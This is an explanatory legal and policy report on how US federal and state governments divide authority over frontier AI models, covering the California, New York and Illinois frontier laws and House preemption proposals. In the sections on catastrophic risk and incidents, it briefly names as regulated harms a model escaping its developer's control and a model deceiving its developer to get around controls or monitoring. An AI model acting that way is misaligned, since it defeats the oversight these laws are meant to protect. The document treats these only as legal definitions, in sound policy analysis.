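# Federal and state authority over frontier AI models and critical infrastructure in the United States

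## What is being divided, and between whom

The U.S. federal government and the states both claim the power to regulate artificial intelligence. They disagree most sharply over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build and people in every state use. The dispute extends to critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, water supplies, hospitals and other systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. Frontier models could damage these systems and also depend on some of them, because the data centers that train and run the models need land and a great deal of electricity.

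By early December 2026, three states had enacted laws on frontier models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA, or SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA, or SB 315). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys these laws. On December 2, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Two related House proposals would change that. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA) is a discussion draft from June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act is a narrower bill introduced in July.

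### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

All three state laws define a frontier model as a type of "foundation model", which is a model trained on broad data that produces general output and that users can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same wording as the California law, which appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

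An operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares the total number of operations used to train a model, which engineers call training compute, to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A processor that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such processors running at full speed would need about 116 days. Later training also counts toward the threshold, so a model exceeds it if the developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

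A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a frontier model. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order of October 2023, in which President Biden required companies to notify the government before they developed models above it. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the American threshold was above every model then in existence, so it would apply only to the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold appears in the FRONTIER Act and in a Utah bill that failed in 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes.

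Compute appeals to legislators mainly because developers can measure it and estimate it before training starts. The public cares about risk, however, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for it. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both relationships are loose. A compute threshold also keeps the regulated group small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry stays low.

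Critics have attacked the number from the start. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called it arbitrary and pointed to training methods that reach the same performance with far less computing. Better data and new model designs also reduce the computing needed, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. California's legislature conceded part of this in the TFAIA, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk as well.

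A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10^26 operations at two in April 2025 and, by extrapolation, forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. It also forecast that only 14 to 16 models would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run at any one time. If these forecasts hold, most of the models above the threshold in 2028 would no longer be at the frontier.

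Somebody therefore has to keep the definition up to date, which gives them real power. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that regulators probably won't find such updating easy, and proposes regulating the large companies at the frontier instead of the models, as the law already does in banking and insurance. The $500 million revenue test is a small step in that direction.

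### One release, fifty states

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The developer runs copies of the file in data centers and sells access over the internet, or publishes the file for anyone to download. Users in Ohio and Oregon get the same model, usually on the same day.

Developers can treat states differently in some ways, such as by switching off a feature for users in one state or withdrawing from that state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, warned on the panel that Keith covered that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. But much of what legislators want to influence happens before any user sees the model. The developer trains it once, tests it once and protects one set of weights against theft. When one state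 gets a developer to improve its testing, the whole country gets the better-tested model, and a state that delays a release may delay it for everyone.

The state laws also reach companies based elsewhere. California's definitions depend on computing power and revenue, not on where the training took place. From January 1, 2027, Illinois will forbid a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" without a current disclosure statement on file. A company with offices in San Francisco and customers in Chicago and New York will have to deal with three state governments over a single model. Data centers are simpler in this respect because each one has a fixed site and draws its power from a particular grid.

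### Norms, company policies and technical standards

The federal and state governments are competing to set norms, meaning expectations that bind a developer in law or in effect. An expectation binds in effect when a developer can lawfully refuse it but would be ruined by doing so. For instance, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining an oversight scheme. A developer could decline to join, but would then have trouble training a frontier model.

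A company can drop its own safety policy, so the policy is not yet a norm in this sense. By 2025 the major developers had already published such policies, usually as "frontier AI frameworks" on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk (the risk of mass death, mass injury or very large property damage). Under the TFAIA, a large frontier developer must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

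The company still decides most of what its safety framework says. California's legislature listed ten topics that a framework must cover but set no level of safety for any of them. The act lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so in practice the developer has to keep only the promises currently on its website. Even so, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

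Engineers and standards bodies write voluntary technical standards to describe good practice in areas such as testing and computer security, and companies can choose whether to adopt them. The TFAIA requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but does not prescribe any particular one. If a developer states in its framework that it follows a standard, however, departing from that standard violates the framework and therefore the law.

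Government guidance can become binding in the same way. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute for the state's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the document and then fails to do so violates California law, even if the document is not binding under federal law.

### Five tasks

Setting and maintaining a norm takes five kinds of work:

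- defining who is covered, that is, which models and companies the rules reach;
- writing the standard that those companies must meet;
- checking whether they meet it;
- receiving incident reports, for example when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model;
- penalising a developer that breaks the rules, or halting what it is doing.

Legislators rarely assign all of this to one body. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the GAAIA draft would divide it. Congress would set the definitions, and the Secretary of Commerce could write detailed rules under them. A licensed private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organization, would check each large developer every six months. Incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.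 Either a state attorney general or the federal attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the rules.

The same draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but would give them a share in enforcement, so "federal" alone describes it poorly. State authority is also divided. In California, one agency advises on definitions, another receives incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The TFAIA provides for fines but gives no official the power to stop a release.

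### The constitutional starting point

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, and every federal statute must rest on at least one of them. The most useful for regulating AI is the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court enforced a limit on that power in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), striking down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity with a substantial effect on interstate trade. A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in all the others is much more clearly engaged in interstate commerce, so Congress has a strong constitutional basis for regulating frontier models.

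States can pass laws without a specific grant of power in the Constitution. They hold a general power, which lawyers call the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. States use it to set building codes and license doctors, and in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold compulsory smallpox vaccination. The frontier model laws draw on the same power because they address risks of death, injury and destruction. Its limits include the individual rights in the Constitution and a court-made rule against state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade with other states.

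Both levels may therefore regulate the same company for the same conduct. If their laws conflict, valid federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption." For example, New York had granted a monopoly over steamboats in its waters, but Thomas Gibbons ran a rival boat under a federal license for the coastal trade. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court held that the monopoly had to give way to the federal licensing law.

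Congress can also displace state law by saying so in a statute. It can set a minimum that states may exceed, forbid them to require more, or suspend their laws for a time. Preemption always requires a valid federal law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Whether such measures can displace state law is disputed.

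Cities and counties have little role in the dispute over who regulates frontier models, because a state can override local law much as Congress can override state law. The TFAIA overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the AISMA reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state government. By its own terms, the TFAIA does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

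In December 2026, the five tasks fall mostly to state bodies, some of which have yet to start. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that this office and the attorney general will share enforcement. Illinois will begin requiring disclosure statements on the same day, and frameworks and audits a year later. The table below lists the bodies each law names. Its federal column omits general and emergency powers not specific to frontier models.

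| Task | Federal | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining who is covered | None | Legislature | Legislature | General Assembly |
| Writing the standard | None | Legislature; developers | Legislature; Department of Financial Services; developers | General Assembly; developers |
| Checking compliance | CAISI (voluntary tests) | None named | Department of Financial Services | Private auditors |
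| Receiving incident reports | None | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Penalising or halting | None | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

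## State laws on frontier models

The three state laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois borrowed from California's. In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after objections from the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced SB 53, which became the TFAIA. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's section on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

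New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The changes replaced the act's original text with one close to California's law before the act took effect. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the AISMA in July. He told reporters that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

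### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish a "system card" or "model card", a document on a model's abilities and test results, and all three laws accept one that contains the required information.

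A large developer's safety framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the measures the company takes when a model reaches them, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Every three months, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments it has made of the risks from internal use. California lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule, while New York requires its regulator to agree to one.

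All three laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
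- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would probably fall outside this definition, even though the losses would total $2 billion. The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and they do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

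### Incidents and whistleblowers

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to decide what "discover" means, because the act does not define it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

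The state laws' definition of an incident leaves a large gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt with them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the GAAIA draft does not require actual harm. The state laws do cover one kind of event in which nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

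California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but mainly a small group of "covered employees" whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the act. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

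California's act, in the copy that AGORA holds, helps these employees in court. If an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. Connecticut enacted whistleblower protection for employees of large frontier developers in May 2026, and it takes effect on October 1, according to the National Law Review.

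### Where the laws differ

The table below compares the main terms of the three laws.

| | California (TFAIA) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AISMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
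| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
| Model report | At or before release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
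| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcing office | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security for disclosure statements |
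| Power to write rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute | General | None stated |

Most of these differences would place little burden on a developer. The reporting deadlines matter more in an emergency, and the audit requirement sets Illinois apart. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's sections on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see unredacted material, although the developer can forbid copying or insist that the auditor read it on the premises. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

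New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Large developers share the cost of running each state's scheme.

The main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so. The maximum penalties are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. Every large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A company could owe more for several violations, because the state laws do not clearly cap the total for a single day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The New York and Illinois acts expressly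 give private citizens no right to sue.

New York, like California, would accept future federal rules as a substitute only for incident reporting. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, compliance with an approved federal regime could satisfy the whole act, but that regime would have to require outside audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

### California's rules for auditors

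In September 2026, California became the first state to regulate people who audit AI, though it still does not require frontier developers to undergo audits. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the latter as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. The laws apply to AI audits in general, including those of smaller companies and models well behind the frontier.

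SB 813 lets auditors apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for a voluntary credential as an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency can suspend or end the designation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the application requirements and criteria. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

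Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone in California from selling or conducting a covered audit without registering with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

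Companies have a reason to volunteer for an audit because SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, although it does not settle the case. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented the law as a response to federal inaction. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* quotes him as saying that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

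On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. These are ideas for further work, and developers are not yet required to adopt them.

### How one framework serves every state

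A large developer can satisfy the California and New York laws with a single safety framework, and the Illinois law as well when its framework duty begins in 2028. It has little reason to write a separate framework for each state, because the ten topics are the same, the framework covers the company's frontier models wherever customers use them, and the company must post it on a public website. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California as identical.

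Where the laws differ, a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. A company that must report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours will by then have done nearly all the work for California's report. Users in Texas, where none of these laws applies, can read the same framework as users in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard".

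The Illinois audits could likewise affect enforcement in other states. The auditor will examine whether a developer follows its own framework, and the developer must publish the findings with redactions. If the same framework is in force in California, a failure to follow it violates California law too. California's attorney general could then investigate on the basis of the Illinois report, even though California requires no audit.

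This is still mostly a prediction based on the statutes, because two of the three laws have not taken effect. The arrangement also depends on the states keeping their laws consistent. New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, and any legislature can amend its act. If a fourth state adopted a conflicting rule, companies would have to write a second framework or leave that market. Congress could also preempt the state laws.

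### Limits on what the states can run

Illinois's AISMA requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", but it gives no agency explicit authority to define these terms by regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects this to cause problems because developers choose and pay their auditors, who he argues will compete to cause their clients the least difficulty.

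The act contains some protection against that. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, payment cannot depend on the findings, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The attorney general could also argue that a company that hired an incompetent auditor had failed to obtain the audit the law requires. Without detailed rules, though, a court would have to decide what competence means in a field with little settled practice. A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by hiring an IVO that California has designated, but neither state requires it to.

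New York, by contrast, gives broad power to write rules to the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers pay the costs of the department's new AI office. Choosing a financial regulator makes some sense if regulators should supervise large companies as institutions, as the Carnegie paper proposed. But the office will still need people who can judge the quality of a company's tests for, say, dangerous biological capabilities. Bullock doubts, for both practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department might.

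California's frontier AI law, the TFAIA, is easy to satisfy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", which describes risk measures briefly and in general terms. He thinks it complies with the law, and that the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. The law may even discourage detail, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones.

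New York may be better placed to deal with a vague framework. Its act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, a phrase missing from the California and Illinois texts. The new office could also write rules on what counts as enough detail, although a company might challenge them in court. Illinois's audits will probably help less. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the law and followed its framework, but does not have to assess whether the framework would keep the risk at an acceptable level, so a company that promises little could pass.

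### The enforcement record

No enforcement action, fine or official count of incidents under the three laws had become public by early December 2026. Only California's framework and reporting rules were in force, so only California's attorney general could have brought a case under them. Wiener said in February, when his law was a month old, that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness. The state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system then, and developers had to report through the contact details on its website.

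Incidents may have occurred even though there is no public count. All three states exempt individual incident reports from public records requests, and the narrow definition of a reportable incident means that many serious failures would never produce a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries starting January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and the Illinois agency has until January 1, 2029. The summaries will give anonymous, aggregated figures, so readers may learn how many incidents a state reviewed but not which companies reported them.

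## How Congress could displace state law

A single act of Congress could end enforcement of all three state frontier laws. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed four texts that would displace some or all state AI law, and the reach of each depends on a few words.

### Kinds of preemption

In express preemption, Congress displaces state law through explicit language in a statute. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

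Field preemption occurs when federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that a court concludes Congress left no room for states to regulate it. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry federal registration papers because Congress had occupied the field of registering foreign nationals.

Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients could not sue generic drug makers under state law over weak warnings, because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label.

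All four AI texts rely on express preemption. Field and conflict preemption have little basis until Congress passes a statute on frontier models. If it does, conflict preemption could displace state laws that the express preemption clause does not cover. It can displace state law even if the statute has a clause meant to protect it, as the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags.

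Legislators have several ways to write an express clause:

- A floor is a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and a state may require more.
- A ceiling bars states from asking for more than federal law does. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food bill that would displace state rules "not identical to" the federal ones.
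- A freeze, or moratorium, bars state laws for a fixed time. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years.
- A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal act leaves alone. The same food bill would spare rules that voters adopted by ballot measure before September 1997, such as California's Proposition 65 on chemical warnings.

A freeze may last beyond its original expiration date. Congress extended the ban on internet access taxes several times and made it permanent in 2016.

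### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems. The bill exempted generally applicable laws, which do not single out AI. Bullock describes the plan as replacing all other state AI laws with essentially nothing. In the Senate, supporters made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California enacted the TFAIA less than three months later.

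A moratorium without accompanying federal rules also carries a constitutional risk. Congress may override state laws, but it may not tell state legislatures what to enact. For that reason, the Supreme Court in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. It held that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, such as by giving them rights or duties. Supporters of the moratorium could have replied that it gave AI companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, much as the airline law does for airlines. Later drafts carry less of this risk because they combine preemption with federal duties for developers.

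After the defeat in the Senate, the Trump administration tried an executive order in December 2025 and then returned to Congress. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework, a list of what it wanted in a statute, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would stop states from doing three things:

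- regulating the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon";
- unduly burdening lawful uses of AI;
- penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

Under the framework, states could still enforce generally applicable laws that protect children, including laws against AI-generated sexual abuse material. But "unduly burdening" is vague, and a statute that used this phrase could displace many state rules on the use of AI. The framework itself displaces no state law because it is a list of recommendations.

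Some Republican state legislators were unwilling to wait for Congress. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, said she liked the idea of strong federal legislation but wanted states to keep their power to pass laws until it existed. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator, said Congress "just takes too long". Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative whose frontier bill failed after the White House opposed it, said Congress was in gridlock and could not act. Paxton's position would allow preemption once a strong federal law was in place, but the 2025 moratorium did not offer such a law.

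### GAAIA's three-year freeze

The GAAIA draft, released on June 4, 2026, combined preemption with federal rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. For three years, Section 121 would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that states would keep their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment.

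The draft defines development broadly to include choosing what to train a model for, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it meets the thresholds for safety or capability. Section 121 covers "any" AI model, but the draft's main federal safety duties apply only to large frontier developers. A state would therefore lose power over the development of small models that those duties do not cover.

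The main federal duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress let both the duties and the freeze lapse, California could probably enforce the TFAIA again, because a preempted law remains on the books unless the state repeals it. If Congress renewed only the freeze, the result would be close to the 2025 moratorium.

In return, states would share in enforcement, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called "cooperative federalism" in a Q&A about the draft. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive companies' confidential reports. But they would be enforcing a standard that their own legislatures could not raise.

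Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticized it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

### How a few words decide the reach

Courts start with the wording of an express preemption clause to decide which state laws it displaces. Since *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court has applied no presumption in favor of state law to such clauses. No federal preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", according to Bullock, so courts have no direct precedent for interpreting it in section 121.

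Bullock compares the phrase "specifically regulating" with two others. A clause that displaces every state law "relating to" a subject covers any law that refers to that subject or has a connection with it. The federal law on spam email is much narrower and displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Under that wording, a court applies a facial test, checking whether the text of the state law names and regulates the forbidden subject. "Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two, and Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test, asking what the state law makes companies do in practice, whatever its text claims to regulate.

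The leading example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law bars states from adding to or changing the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned slaughtering pigs that could not walk and selling their meat. The state argued that the sales ban regulated only meat sales, which the federal clause did not mention. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defense because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The Court reasoned that a state could otherwise regulate any slaughterhouse practice by banning the sale of meat produced that way.

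Section 121 could work the same way. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves. The law would pass a facial test because it regulates an offer to the public. Under a functional test, a court would ask how a company could comply. If the company can comply without changing the model, by checking users' ages or filtering the chatbot's replies, the law regulates deployment. If only retraining works, the law in effect regulates development and is probably preempted. The outcome would depend on evidence about how well filters work, which could change within the three years.

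The analogy has limits because the meat law's preemption clause is broader than section 121, as Bullock acknowledges, and because GAAIA expressly protects rules on activities after deployment. A court might give that protection more weight than he expects. Bullock still thinks the freeze would almost certainly displace much more than the three frontier laws, including a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

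Bullock objects even more to losing the laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as models become more dangerous. He would accept one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, comes much closer to one-to-one preemption. Two more members from each party joined them as sponsors. According to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), section 9(b) would bar states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

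- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, of its test results on such risk, and of related facts about a model;
- outside audits and verification of that work, including any requirement to obtain certification or approval before release;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

A savings clause would let states keep generally applicable laws, rules for the companies and people who use AI systems, laws that protect minors, and rules on the AI that state governments buy or use. The rules for users must not impose substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. Laws that protect minors have no such condition, so a child-safety law could stand even if developers had to retrain their models to comply.

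Unlike GAAIA, which has a three-year limit, the bill sets no end date for Section 9 or for the act as a whole. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also mentions no limit. Calling the bill a three-year freeze confuses it with GAAIA. States would lose fewer powers than under GAAIA, but the loss would last until Congress changed the law.

The word "new" causes a larger problem because the bill does not define it. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act becomes law, in which case the TFAIA, the RAISE Act and the AISMA would all survive. It could also mean obligations that the federal act does not already impose, so that a state could keep a duty only if it matched the federal one. Or it could mean any obligation that exists because of state law. Trahan's office names the three state laws as the clause's targets, and the bar on "enforcing"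 as well as "adopting" requirements also suggests that the clause covers existing laws. But a judge who starts with the text might hesitate to read "new" as having no effect. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. The parts on disclosure and audits mostly concern catastrophic risk, but the part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" in general. If thieves copied the weights of a model trained with 10^25 operations, which is below the federal threshold, the developer would have no federal duty to report the theft. A state law aimed at AI developers probably could not require a report either. The gap could grow because the Commerce Department could raise the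 federal thresholds but not lower them.

In another respect, section 9(b) is narrow. It covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but it does not clearly cover a state law that sets a safety requirement directly. If Illinois required every frontier developer to maintain a working way to shut its models down, for example, the state could argue that section 9(b) does not preempt this requirement because it involves no disclosure, audit or report. Trahan's office describes section 9 as matching preemption to the functions the act itself takes on, which supports the state's argument.

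A developer could reply that the shutdown rule conflicts with the purposes of the federal act, and that the condition on the protection for user rules suggests Congress wanted states out of model development altogether. But the condition only limits one savings clause and does not itself forbid anything. Under the present text, a state might still be able to require a safety measure after losing the power to ask for a safety report.

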